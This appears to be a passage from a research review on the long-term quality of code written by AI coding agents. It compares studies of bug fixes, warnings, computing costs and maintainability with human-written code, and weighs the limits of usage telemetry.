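Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences between projects. They vary widely in how often they rewrite their code, and agents are not spread evenly among them. For example, repositories with Devin code had a median of nine contributors, compared with four for the rest.

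### What survival can say about late defects

In the re-analysis, developers had changed about 20% of the supervised agents' lines and 22% of Devin's by the end of 2025, compared with 25% of the human lines. Most of the agents' code will therefore stay in place long enough for late defects to matter.

Developers change code for many reasons, so how long these lines last does not show whether they are any good. In the lingo.dev project, one commit with a title beginning with "fix" changed 128 lines that Devin had written, but it only adjusted their style to satisfy an automatic check. A survival study that counts every edit as a failure records 128 failures, although the program's behavior did not change. Across the data set, about 19% of the edits to a line's content changed only spaces. Other edits extend a feature that works well, and developers are most likely to extend the features that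 people use.

Unchanged lines are just as ambiguous. In the invoice example, the fix added a new line and left the agent's sixty lines unchanged. A survival study would still count all sixty as surviving, so it would miss the defect.

A latent defect normally sits in code that nobody has changed, except perhaps cosmetically, so hidden defects make agent code look more durable. Code can also last because nobody works on it. According to LeadDev, GitClear found that changes to code untouched for more than 12 months have fallen by 74% since 2023. If developers revisit old code less often, it will last longer without being any better, and they will have fewer chances to find its defects.

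Rahman and colleagues looked for evidence of this problem in *Will It Survive?* They reasoned that if agent code lasted only because its defects surface later, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to it. The share was only slightly larger, and the difference could be due to chance. But this test can detect only delays that end within the study's observation window, because fixes made later are not counted.

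That window is short for security flaws. If vulnerabilities in agent code surface at the rate Alexopoulos and colleagues found for human code, then of the flaws that developers ever fix, they will fix only about 1% within two weeks of the merge and about 10% within five months, the minimum follow-up in this study.

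## Bug fixes that agent code needs after merging

Survival studies count every kind of edit, so researchers studying defects have to separate the edits that fix something, called corrective maintenance, from the rest. Xia and Miller did this for lines added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Agent and human lines changed at similar rates overall, but agent lines needed more fixes.

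### Fixes per line

Each repository had at least ten pull requests from agents and ten from people, with agent activity in at least three months. For every added line, Xia and Miller looked for the later commit that changed or deleted it and classified that commit by purpose. Their program scored each commit on the kinds of file it touched and the words in its title, and passed unclear cases to a language model. To check the program, one of the researchers labelled 100 commits by hand. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

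The hazard ratios below compare agent lines with human lines in the same repository.

| Kind of change | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| All corrective changes | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Bug fixes | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Security fixes | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| Reverts | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |

An interval that includes 1 is consistent with no difference, so the data show a difference only for bug fixes and for corrective changes as a whole. Commits that tidied formatting or prepared a release changed agent lines less often, which partly offset the extra fixes.

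Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The agent rate was about 50% higher, a difference of 13 lines in every 1,000. The confidence interval is wide, so the true increase over the human rate could be as small as 5% or larger than 100%.

Agent code can receive more fixes than human code without having more defects, if its defects are found sooner. Suppose 1,000 agent lines and 1,000 human lines each contain 100 faulty ones. If people find and fix 40 of the agent's faults within 180 days but only 27 of the human ones, the study would show more fixes in agent code, just as it would if agent code had more defects. Agent code is also newer on average, which complicates such comparisons.

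Xia and Miller also ran static analysis on the changed files before and after each commit, a measure that does not depend on anyone noticing a fault. Agent commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per line of source code as human commits, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. They also added outside packages with known vulnerabilities at 1.10 times the human rate per changed line in the files that list dependencies.

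Fixes made up a larger share of a project's commits as agent code accumulated. When the agents' share of the code was ten percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was a fix were 8% higher. In a project where 25% of commits were fixes, that increase in the odds would bring the figure to about 26.5%.

Part of that increase could come from people using agents to fix existing bugs. Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix keywords in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. Among open-source agents, the figures were 48.2% against 35.9% for OpenHands and 37.6% against 30.0% for Aider. In 18 of 20 projects, bug fixes made up a larger share of commits after the project started using Claude Code. A team that uses an agent to clear a backlog of old bugs will record more fixes even if the agent's own code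 has no bugs.

This can't explain everything, because Xia and Miller found a similar increase (8.6%) when they counted only human commits. But their model has no term for the calendar month, so anything else that made fixes more common during the year, while agent code was growing, would produce the same pattern.

### Fixes that repair a particular pull request

Bug fixes often change lines that were not faulty, so counting changed lines measures defects only roughly. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) asked whether a later pull request fixed a fault that a specific earlier one had introduced. They studied merged pull requests in the AIDev dataset from repositories with at least 500 stars.

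To count as a candidate fix, the later pull request had to carry a "fix" label, merge within 30 days and edit at least one of the same files, excluding files that almost every change touches, such as changelogs. Two of the researchers read 50 pairs of pull requests and agreed on 45. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged another 4,716 pairs. One of the researchers checked a sample and confirmed 54 of the 60 pairs that the model had called direct fixes.

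Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 1,032 had a candidate fix but only 203 had a verified one. Counting all 1,032 as faulty would have overstated the number of faulty pull requests about fivefold.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people using only pull requests from the period that both groups covered. In that period, 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

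The comparison covers 74 agent pull requests and 95 human ones that needed a fix. Almost all of the 74 must have come from Codex or Devin, because the common cut-off date left only four pull requests from Cursor and no verified fixes for Copilot. In both groups, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

Neither of these studies would have counted the fix in the invoice example, which came after 266 days and only added a line.

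In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed AI-generated code for 90 days. They searched GitHub and found 19,816 files with comments crediting an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They compared the AI commits with human commits made in the same projects before the first credited use of AI. The two groups differed little in the first seven days. By 30 and 90 days, developers had changed the AI code more often than the human code, and commits with words like "fix" or "revert" in their messages were slightly more likely to follow the AI code. A small number of commits with repeated follow-up work accounted for most of the difference.

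That result is weaker evidence about agents than the other two, because most of the credited tools were general chatbots and the human code came from an earlier stage of each project. The search for words like "fix" also resembles the unverified stage of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' method. Four in five of the agent pull requests that appeared to have a fix at that stage had no verified fix.

Mao and colleagues also ran static analysis but got a different result from Xia and Miller. The AI code had fewer warnings than human code (10.0 against 13.6 per 1,000 lines) and about the same number of high-risk ones. The two studies used different scanners, and about half of the warnings in Mao's study concerned unused code, which is seldom a security problem. A short function copied from a chatbot and checked by a developer may also have fewer flaws than a change an agent made on its own.

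### Warning signs at the time of the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent pull requests with and without a verified fix on four measures: time under review, number of commits, amount of rewriting before the merge, and number of review comments and similar items. Across all repositories, the two groups were nearly identical. The pull requests that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and received slightly fewer comments. These measures would therefore give reviewers little help in deciding which pull requests to concentrate on.

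Within a repository, the number of commits in a pull request was the clearest sign that it would need a fix after merging. When two pull requests touched the same number of files, the one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Few pull requests differ that much, since the median for agents was about three commits. Having twice as many commits corresponds to about 1.7 times the odds. An agent that needed many attempts before the merge was probably working on something difficult or had misunderstood the task.

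More review comments were also associated with more fixes within a repository, but with fewer across all repositories. Both can be true because reviewers probably comment most on the changes that worry them, while projects that review little may let more faults through.

Xia and Miller found something similar when they compared 177 projects. For each project, they calculated a hazard ratio for how quickly agent lines changed relative to human lines. They then tested whether six project characteristics could explain the differences between projects. The share of pull requests merged without review had the clearest association, with the hazard ratio rising about 6% for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share.

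The evidence that unreviewed agent code needs more bug fixes is thin. The hazard ratio covers all changes, including new features, so it doesn't isolate bug fixes. The confidence interval runs from almost no effect to about 12% for every ten points, and the researchers chose the six characteristics after looking at a longer list, which makes a chance finding more likely. Together, the six explain only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also be young ones that often rewrite their code.

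The study's discussion links weak testing to more changes in agent code, but its estimate links weak testing to fewer changes. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether testing reduces or increases these changes.

### Evidence that agent code causes fewer bugs

Khosravani and Mockus reached the opposite conclusion from their census of public repositories. They took commits in which people fixed bugs and looked at the commit immediately before each fix in the same file. They then calculated, for each agent:

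$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of human bug fixes that directly follow an agent commit}}{\text{agent's share of all commits in the project}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that an agent's commits are as likely as anyone else's to come just before a human fix. Claude Code's ratio is 0.33. If an agent with that ratio made 10% of a project's commits, only 3.3% of the human fixes would come just after one of them. The census also compared how often later commits reverted the agents' work.

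| Agent | Ratio for preceding human bug fixes | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.33 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenHands | 0.38 | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Aider | 0.56 | 0.17% | 0.90% |

The ratios rely on a simplified form of SZZ, which assumes the last commit to a file caused the bug, although that commit may have changed an unrelated part of the file.

More seriously, the ratios leave out every bug that an agent fixed. Xia and Miller found that agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent lines. Suppose again that an agent makes 10% of the commits and causes 10% of the bugs, but fixes half of its own bugs and none of anyone else's. For every 100 bugs, people fix 90 in human code and 5 in the agent's. Only 5 of these 95 fixes are to the agent's code, so the ratio is 0.53 even though the agent's code is as faulty as human code. That is close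 to Aider's figure but well above Claude Code's.

Missing data could also distort the ratios. Between 15% and 46% of the later commits are absent from the database, so the commit that seems to come right before a fix often doesn't. For that reason, Khosravani and Mockus call the ratios their weakest evidence on code quality.

In a comparison on 357 cases, the shortcut and ordinary line-by-line tracing agreed 99% of the time on whether an agent or a person had caused the bug. But line-by-line tracing attributed the bug to an agent in only 1.1% of the cases, or about four, so a method that always answered "a person" would have agreed with it just as often.

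The revert rates are more direct evidence, and they are favorable for Claude Code and Aider. But they cover only a small part of corrective work, because developers usually fix a fault with new code instead of undoing the original change. Xia and Miller's estimate for reverts is too uncertain to show whether the rate for agents is lower or higher.

### Deciding which commits are bug fixes

All of these results except the reverts depend on how bug fixes are identified, and Rahman and colleagues found that the method used can reverse the direction of the result. In their November 2026 re-analysis, they repeated Xia and Miller's comparison on their own 215 repositories. Agent lines had a hazard ratio for corrective changes of 0.68 when fixes were identified by keyword rules and 1.37 when they were identified by language models. Neither figure differs reliably from 1.

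The keyword rules look for signs such as a title that begins with "fix:". Developers also use that word for formatting changes and repairs to failing automated checks, as in the lingo.dev commit that reformatted 128 lines written by Devin. The rules labeled 584 commits as bug fixes when all three language models agreed on a different category, and made the opposite error only 57 times.

To compare the methods, Rahman and colleagues labelled 618 of the commits by hand. The keyword rules agreed with these labels at a kappa of 0.38, and the language models at 0.69 to 0.71. Two people who labelled the same 100 commits agreed at 0.68, so the models did about as well as a second person. Xia and Miller's score of 0.94 looks high by comparison. Their rules may have been better, but they checked only 100 commits.

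The models' labels therefore deserve more weight than the keywords. They produce a hazard ratio close to Xia and Miller's 1.49, but it neither confirms nor contradicts that result, because it is based on only 5,303 commits that changed code, compared with more than 170,000 in their study.

Even a good classifier makes mistakes, but researchers can correct for them if they know how often they occur. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of real bug fixes and wrongly labels 10% of other commits as fixes. If it labels 27% of all commits as fixes, the true share $x$ satisfies

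$$0.8x + 0.1(1 - x) = 0.27$$

which gives about 24%. Rahman and colleagues made a correction of this kind, with error rates from their hand-labelled commits. They estimated that bug fixes made up 24.0% of the commits that changed code from supervised agents, 24.4% of those that changed Devin's code and 23.6% of those that changed human code.

These almost identical shares are compatible with a hazard ratio of 1.37. A fix that rewrites 500 lines counts once in the shares but 500 times in the hazard ratio, so a few large fixes could raise the ratio without affecting the shares much. The shares also don't measure how often code changes.

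Small details of a keyword rule can also change the results. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tested rules that matched letters anywhere in a message instead of whole words. The keyword "auth" then matched the "Co-authored-by" line in agents' commits. Preventive work, which aims to avoid future problems, appeared to make up 29.7% of the changes to agent code and 18.8% of those to human code, and the overall difference between the two groups doubled. This error did not inflate the number of bug fixes, but a similar one in a bug-fix rule could make agent code look faulty simply because agents' commits include a co-author line.

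Agent code probably needs somewhat more fixes than human code in its first months. The two studies with the clearest evidence for this used different data and different definitions of a fix, and the main evidence against them excludes repairs made by agents. But the lower bounds of both confidence intervals are close to 1, so the excess could be very small.

### Who repairs agent code

The studies also seem to disagree about who does the repairs.

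| Study | What it counts | Follow-up | Share made by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes to agent pull requests | 30 days | 27.4% |
| Xia and Miller | Agent lines changed by a bug fix | Up to 13 months | More than half |
| Rahman and colleagues | Commits that first changed agent code, for any reason | 5 to 12 months | 87.7% |

In the first study, the agent that wrote the original code also opened 69.6% of the fixes, and other agents opened the remaining 3.0%.

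Much of the gap may come from how the studies identify authors. Codex's commits rarely name the agent. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could still recognise its work from the pull request, but Rahman and colleagues used the account that made the commit, which for Codex is the developer's own. Codex opened about 74 of the 263 verified fixes, all for its own code. Counting those as human would raise the human share from 27% to 56%.

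Claude Code causes a milder version of this problem, because it usually adds a co-author line to commits that a developer makes. When Rahman and colleagues also counted commits with an agent's co-author line as agent work, the human share fell from 87.7% to 83.7%.

The share of later commits made by agents also depends on the length of the follow-up, especially for Devin. Agents made 24.6% of the commits that changed Devin's code in the first week, but 14.3% over the whole period. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge. In a sample of 20 such commits, 14 continued the original work or started the next item in a series, so some apparent repairs may be an agent finishing its task. Copilot returned to its own code after a median of 42 days, and 14 of 20 sampled commits were later maintenance.

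For Devin, Rahman and colleagues' data do not support explaining the rest of the gap by agents doing a larger share of bug fixes than of other changes. Language models labeled about 15% of agents' changes to Devin's code as bug fixes, compared with about 25% of people's changes. However, the agents' figure is based on only 88 commits, and the study could not reproduce the verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted.

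These figures don't show who noticed the fault. When an agent wrote the fix, a developer may still have spent a day finding the bug before briefly describing it to the agent. People probably also do most of the repairs for late defects, since the agents' share of changes is highest soon after the merge. A developer who fixes an agent's bug after eight months may have had no part in the original change.

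## Maintenance and running costs that build up without an incident

Some weaknesses in code never produce a failure that anyone could report. Suppose the agent's invoice feature works correctly but queries the database separately for each line of an invoice, adding 0.2 seconds of processor time to each download. At 1,000 downloads a day, this wastes 200 seconds of computing, which costs next to nothing, but at ten million a day it keeps 23 processors busy around the clock. Every download triggers the weakness, but each customer waits only slightly longer, so the chance that somebody recognises the effect as a fault ($q$ in the formula for the expected detection lag) is close to zero.

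These defects can also take up developers' time. If the agent copied date-formatting code into four files instead of reusing an existing function, anyone who later changes the format has to find all four copies. The change takes an hour instead of ten minutes, and nobody files a bug report about the lost time. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for weaknesses that make later work slower or riskier.

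### Warnings that stay in the code

Liu and colleagues, who documented the bugs in firecrawl and librealsense, also used static analysis to count the weaknesses introduced and fixed by 302,579 commits from five AI tools in 6,299 GitHub projects. They counted a weakness as introduced if it was new and on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it was there before the commit and gone afterwards.

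| Type of issue | Introduced | Share of all issues | Commits that introduced at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 |

A code smell is a pattern that makes working code harder to understand or change. The most common was an error handler that catches every kind of error, like the one in ArchiveBox, with 41,374 cases. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue of any type, and those commits introduced an average of 17.5 issues each. The share of commits that introduced an issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but this is not a fair ranking because the tools worked in different projects.

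The agents also removed 439,817 code smells, 7,069 more than they added. However, they added more correctness and security issues than they fixed, with about 1.5 security issues added for each one fixed.

The surplus of removed smells is only 1.6%, and the counting method could account for it. The analysis matches old issues by type, message and approximate line number. If an agent inserts 300 lines above an old issue, the analysis may miss the issue at its new line and count it as fixed. It won't count the same issue as introduced, because the agent didn't change that line. Liu and colleagues also left out commits that only delete code, which works against the agents. The safest conclusion is that the agents added and removed about the same number of smells. The excess of security issues is too large to attribute to the counting method, but a growing program tends to collect more warnings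 whoever writes it.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether each issue was still present in the project's latest version.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present | Share still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |
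| All | 464,900 | 105,364 | 22.7% |

The share of issues still present shows no steady trend with age, although it would fall if developers removed issues at a steady rate. Each age group contains different commits from a different mix of projects, which may hide a trend. Nearly 79% of even the newest issues were already gone, so developers seem to remove most issues either soon after the commit or not for a long time.

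That early loss is hard to reconcile with the survival studies, in which developers had changed only about a fifth of the agents' merged lines after five to twelve months. Part of the explanation may be that Liu and colleagues searched every branch of each project, so their data can include commits that nobody ever merged. Issues in those commits would be missing from the latest version even though nobody had fixed them. The researchers also count an issue as resolved if someone deleted or entirely rewrote the file.

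A few enormous commits could also distort the result, and the accuracy check suggests that they did. Two of the researchers inspected 99 issues by hand and judged 85.9% to be real problems and the rest false alarms. In 84.8% of cases, the program was right about whether an issue was still present. It found 81.2% of the issues that had survived, and 86.7% of the issues it labelled as surviving had survived.

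Those percentages imply that the program labelled 45 of the 99 issues as surviving, which is twice the share in the full data and too large a difference to be chance. The 99 issues came from commits that the researchers had already verified by hand, so a single commit with thousands of issues probably had much less influence on this sample than on the full data. The share of issues from an ordinary commit that survive may therefore be considerably higher than 22.7%.

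Liu and colleagues decided against a human comparison group because commits without an AI label may still contain AI-written code. Without one, their data can't show whether 22.7% is unusually high, and they cite research in which smells in human-written code also lingered for a long time. The studies that do compare agents with people disagree about which leaves more warnings.

### Computing costs at Google

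A warning is only a prediction that code will be costly, but Tran and colleagues could measure some of the costs directly because Google also records how much computing its code uses. The 3.52 million changes they studied cover all of Google's main languages, but the results on quality come from 10.46 million lines of C++, which programmers choose when speed matters. Over the year of the study, AI's share of the code with a known author rose from 29% to 69%.

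| Measure | AI-written C++ relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Review comments that block a change until resolved | 1.92 times |
| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Time until merge | 1.19 times |
| Build failures | About 1.3 times |
| Changes reverted | About 0.9 times |
| Warnings about needless copying and memory use | 1.39 times |
| Warnings about correctness and safety | 0.94 times |

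The figures for review, build failures and reverts are not adjusted for differences between the changes. The median AI-written change affected 89 lines and the median human-written change affected 33, so reviewers would probably have commented more on the AI changes even if the code had been equally good.

The lower revert rate suggests fewer sudden failures but is weak evidence about slow costs. Developers revert a change when it breaks something that people notice quickly, and a function that wastes memory seldom does. AI-written changes also contained a higher share of new code (a median of 83%, against 60%), and new code may have few users at first.

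Tran and colleagues measured running costs by comparing functions written mostly by AI with functions typed mostly by people, about 6,000 of each, matched by how much editing they had received. They tracked each group's share of the processor time and memory that its applications used. By early 2026, the AI group's share of processor time had grown to 1.31 times its starting level and the human group's to 1.25 times, a difference of about 5%. The AI group's share of memory had grown to almost 1.36 times its starting level and the human group's to 1.25 times, a difference of about 8%.

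These percentages compare growth over a year, so they don't mean that an AI-written function costs 5% more than a human-written one that does the same job. The AI-heavy functions may have gained more features, or developers may have given AI tools a different kind of work.

Some evidence suggests that the style of the code contributes. AI-written code contained about twice as many loops as human code and made fewer calls to the standard library, whose functions experts have optimised. The study's text reports 30% to 40% fewer calls, but one of its tables implies about 60%. AI-written code also more often copied a large object where C++ would have let it hand over the original. Over the year, the AI-heavy functions came to spend a larger share of their processor time on their own instructions and a smaller share in shared libraries. The human-written functions also shifted away from the libraries,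 but by less.

Tran and colleagues suspect that the models write their own loops because they don't know the company's internal libraries. Annie Vella, an engineer at Westpac New Zealand, points out in LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026) that people also rewrite functions they don't know exist, but that people can talk to each other.

If missing knowledge is the cause, better instructions should help. Tran and colleagues tested this on 50 C++ functions that each had at least one warning about inefficiency. They deleted the code inside each function and had a coding agent rewrite it with one of three prompts. With a plain prompt, the new functions had 1.26 warnings on average, close to the originals' 1.28. General feedback lowered the average to 1.22. Feedback that named the specific kinds of inefficiency lowered it to 1.12, which is 11.1% below the plain prompt,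 or seven fewer warnings across the 50 functions.

The targeted feedback also raised an efficiency score based on processor instructions and memory by 31%, from 0.294 to 0.385. A score of 0.5 means that the new function is as efficient as the original, so even with the best prompt, the agent's versions were on balance less efficient than the code they replaced. The experiment did not test whether the feedback lowers costs in production.

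### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

Few other organisations can observe their code as closely as Google, so researchers outside the company have to infer costs from a project's public history. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified adopters by the settings file that Cursor users can add to a project.

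The researchers compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had not adopted Cursor, using difference-in-differences. For example, if warnings rose by 50% in the adopting projects and by 20% in the others over the same period, the researchers would attribute only the additional rise to Cursor. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor. They found no sign that the groups had been diverging before adoption.

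| Outcome | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (no clear effect) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (no clear effect) |

In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits. After two months the gain in speed had disappeared, but the additional warnings and complexity remained.

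Most of this increase came from the amount of new code. In a second model that accounted for each project's growth, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, and complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects. The 9% is the better estimate of how much more complicated the code itself became, but the full increase matters for a team's future workload because the team has to maintain all of its code.

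The second model's coefficient for complexity implies that a 42% rise in complexity reduces the number of lines added in the following month by about 22%. (The study's text describes a stronger effect than its coefficients imply.) This reduction is too small to cancel the initial gain, so He, Miller and colleagues suspect that many developers also used Cursor less after trying it for a while. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, projects continued to add code faster. If the other developers had largely stopped using the tool, they still had the more complex code but were no longer adding code faster.

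A settings file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not how much of the code Cursor wrote. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, and the data end in August 2025. Larger teams with stricter review, or teams with newer tools, may have had different results.

### When somebody else has to extend the code

Complexity scores are useful only if complex code takes longer to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured how long changes took in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. Those who used an AI assistant produced 39 valid solutions, and those who did not produced 37. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

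The 40 developers who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the 35 who extended code written without AI took 173. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the group with AI-assisted code. Code quality after the extension was nearly equal, at 8.49 and 8.44 on the ten-point CodeHealth scale, which comes from the company where Borg works.

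This result rules out a very large penalty for AI-assisted code but not a moderate one. With 75 people, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase finished it, so the comparison leaves out the times of any who gave up because the code was difficult. The task took a few hours on a small program, so the experiment could not measure the effects of a year of changes.

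One participant in the first phase had the AI do as much as it could and submitted 10,788 new lines, compared with a median of 123 for AI users. About 90% of them were comments, tests and a large styling library. The solution received the second-highest CodeHealth score of that phase, 8.88. CodeHealth averages quality over all the code, so it does not reflect the added burden of having so much more of it.

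Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Since then, agents have taken over much of the later work as well. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether agents do worse when they build on agent-written code. They used 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of programming problems with tests. Each task went through the same steps:

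1. The researchers removed the code inside the functions that the task concerns, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. An agent wrote the missing code again. They kept its version only if it passed the project's existing tests without already solving the task.
3. The same model then attempted the original task twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the human original.

In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the model solved fewer tasks when it started from agent code than when it started from human code. It solved more in three and the same number in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a set of long tasks from professional projects. In 454 cases, the model succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and 64% of the time that was the human code. On average, the drop was about twice as large for tasks that reorganise code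 as for bug fixes.

The usual measures of the starting code's size and complexity mostly did not explain the failures. The clearest sign of trouble was a small difference in how the agent's code checked input or handled errors. For example, a function might return an empty list where the original raised an error. The existing tests pass either way, and the difference matters only when later code relies on that behavior.

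The comparison favours the human version because the project's developers wrote the later tests for their own code. An agent's version that behaves differently in some untested case can fail those tests even if it is just as easy to modify. The experiment therefore measures poor maintainability and hidden differences in behaviour together. Both cause trouble in a real project, but more tests before the merge would have revealed only the hidden differences. Patel, Hou and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and the models they used, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are no longer recent.

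### Agents that build on their own code

In that experiment, the agent inherited only a few functions from another agent, inside a program that people had designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) had agents start with an empty folder and keep building on their own design. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for a piece of text. It must then add support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote the first version for Python alone has a lot to rewrite.

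At each stage, the agent sees only the new requirements and its own earlier code, not the tests or the later stages. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed a whole problem. This standard is strict because the tests from all earlier stages still apply, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages when only the new tests counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of the main functions counted.

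Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed from stage to stage. One measure, which they call erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every decision in it:

$$\text{mass} = \text{complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines}}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with complexity above 10}}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

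Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines and complexity 20, and ten functions of 16 lines and complexity 3. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 12 each, so erosion is 200/320, or about 63%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts. In one, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages because the model kept adding similar branches instead of creating a shared helper function. A measure of redundant and duplicated code rose in 75.5% of the attempts, and the average cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last.

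Agent code had an average erosion of 0.68, against 0.34 in 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion also rose in 53% of the GitHub projects, though more slowly. But the agents' programs were small and new, while many of the GitHub projects were large and mature. A small program can easily have most of its logic in one function, and a stage that adds a whole feature changes more than a typical commit.

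It is less clear that this decay made the agents fail. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Cleaner code did not lead to more correct programs within three to eight stages, though it might over a longer history. They cite another benchmark, with 98 linked milestones, on which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

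*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested maintenance over longer stretches of real projects. In each of its 100 tasks, agents start with an old version of a Python project and work towards a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits away. One agent compares the current code with the later version's tests and writes up to five requirements, and another implements them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

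The benchmark's score gives later rounds more weight. If $a_i$ is the progress towards the later version after round $i$, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_i \gamma^i}, \qquad \gamma \ge 1$$

Suppose one agent is at 50% after each of three rounds, while another reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. Their plain averages are equal, but with $\gamma = 2$ the second agent scores 63% and the first still scores 50%. Later rounds count more because an agent whose early code is hard to extend is expected to fall behind in them. But a very capable model could keep making progress despite untidy code, so the score reflects general skill as well as maintainability.

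The number of regressions is easier to interpret. A regression is a change that makes a previously passing test fail. In a project with fewer tests, it could become a latent defect. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions throughout a task less than a quarter of the time, but two Claude Opus models did so more than half the time. Each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and the gains were largest for models released in 2026. The published results of both benchmarks therefore probably understate what the latest models can do. The results for *SlopCodeBench* stop at GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7.

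Chen, Xu and colleagues also compared the models' code with the human version on the tasks the models solved. The agent's code scored better than the human code for 15 of the 20 models on Pylint, a program that checks mostly for local faults and style, but worse for all 20 on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account. Liu and colleagues used Pylint to find code smells in their Python files, so their 484,366 issues may leave out much of the complexity that makes agent-written code expensive to change.

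## What usage data can and cannot detect

Companies that sell coding agents see far more of their agents' work than any outside researcher does. Their tools collect telemetry, which is automatically recorded data about how the software is used, such as whether a developer kept an edit, undid it or complained about it. This data arrives within minutes and covers huge numbers of edits, so the companies use it to compare models and train new ones. Whether it can also reveal late defects depends on how long the tool keeps recording after an edit and whose behaviour it records.

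### What the tools record, and for how long

The oldest signal is whether developers accept a suggestion. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) studied GitHub Copilot when it only completed code as a developer typed. Users accepted 27% of its suggestions. The researchers, who worked at GitHub, also checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the file after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds, so they tracked suggestions for at most ten minutes.

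Ziegler and colleagues examined which of these measures best matched how productive Copilot users felt. Acceptance did, but its correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Whether code lasted 30 seconds was generally a better guide than whether it lasted ten minutes. They suggest that accepted code soon becomes just another part of the program, and that users don't connect later changes with Copilot. That is a sensible reason to stop tracking code early when the aim is to measure satisfaction.

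Acceptance also overstates how much code people keep. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) covers a completion tool for Ansible, which automates the set-up of servers. Users accepted 65.9% of its suggestions, but the rate falls to 49.1% if suggestions they later deleted or heavily edited don't count as accepted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that optimising Copilot for acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and retain. It reports a 20% improvement on this measure but doesn't state how long a character has to stay in the code to count as retained.

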